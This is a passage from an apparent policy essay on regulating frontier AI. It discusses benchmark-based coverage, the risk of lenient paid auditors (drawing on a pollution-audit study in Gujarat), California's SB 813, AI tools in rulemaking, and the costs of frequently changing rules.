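The body would decide which models count as frontier by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would keep updating. Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reports that he expects the industry to pay for the body, and that its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Unlike a compute threshold, benchmarks can detect abilities that a model gains by doing more computation while it answers. But the tests have to be run before anyone knows whether a model is covered, and a developer that doesn't want its model covered might avoid preparing it for them.

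### Will auditors be too lenient?

An auditor whom the client chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. If one auditor fails a model, the developer can hire another next year, so strict auditors lose customers to lenient ones. Credit rating agencies faced this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit, whatever the true level. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors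 were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

California has adopted little of this. A developer can still choose its auditor and pay market rates. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but an auditor could still lose a client that is unhappy with the result. The state could fix this fairly cheaply by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

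Repeat measurements would be harder for AI than for smoke, which inspectors know how to measure. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model would help a criminal build a weapon. Hadfield and Clark's remedy, judging private regulators by results, also works poorly for rare disasters. A careless regulator's clients could go ten years without a disaster, and the government would have no grounds for revoking the regulator's licence.

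A single body like the one Hassabis wants would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. But FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, while an AI body might depend on five or six and could lose a large part of its budget if it displeased one of them. A compulsory levy set by a federal agency would help.

### Can AI speed up regulation?

Governments have started to use AI for some of the slow parts of policymaking. In 2025 British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and the government said the sorting took about two hours. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini model. The department's chief lawyer wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days and told staff that rules needed only to be "good enough", though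 judges who apply hard look review may hold them to a higher standard.

Drafting is also only part of the delay. Suppose that drafting and reading comments take up a fifth of a 39-month process, and that AI does both instantly. The process still takes about 31 months. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow about 220-fold in that time, compared with 860-fold over the full 39 months. This is an improvement, but most of the remaining time is spent on bargaining, waiting and deciding, and AI doesn't speed up political compromise.

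Lobbyists can use the same tools. If they can produce 100,000 different letters about a proposed rule for almost no money, officials will need AI to read them all.

AI models may be better used for monitoring. A regulator could have a model read every published safety framework and incident report and flag changes or contradictions for staff to check. This would greatly reduce the cost of frequent reviews, one of the obstacles McCray and colleagues found. But a regulator that relies on a developer's model to supervise that developer has a conflict of interest, and should at least compare answers from several companies' models.

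### What constant change costs

People need to know what the law requires before they act. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote in 1964 that a government fails to make law at all if it changes its rules so often that people can't plan by them. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would rather have a badly designed rule than one that keeps changing and disrupts their business plans. Frontier developers have large legal departments and can cope with a new threshold each year, but a small company that sells hospital software may not be able to.

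Governments can make rule changes less disruptive by announcing them in advance and making them on a fixed date each year, except in emergencies. They can also revise the details of a duty more often than they change who has to meet it.

The loss of democratic control is harder to deal with. A sunset clause brings a law back to elected legislators, which is why Hamilton liked the idea. Delegation moves decisions away from them. In the EU, a new compute threshold takes effect if the Parliament doesn't object, and few voters will hear of it. Relying on private auditors moves the important choices further from public view. Under SB 813, a designated auditor reports each year on its methods, but it may redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger security.

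Legislators can keep some control by limiting how far an agency can change a rule. A statute could let the agency move the threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, require a vote for anything beyond that, and make the agency publish the evidence for each change. The agency will soon have to wait for the legislature to act again if the range is narrow, but widening it gives officials more power to decide which companies the law covers.
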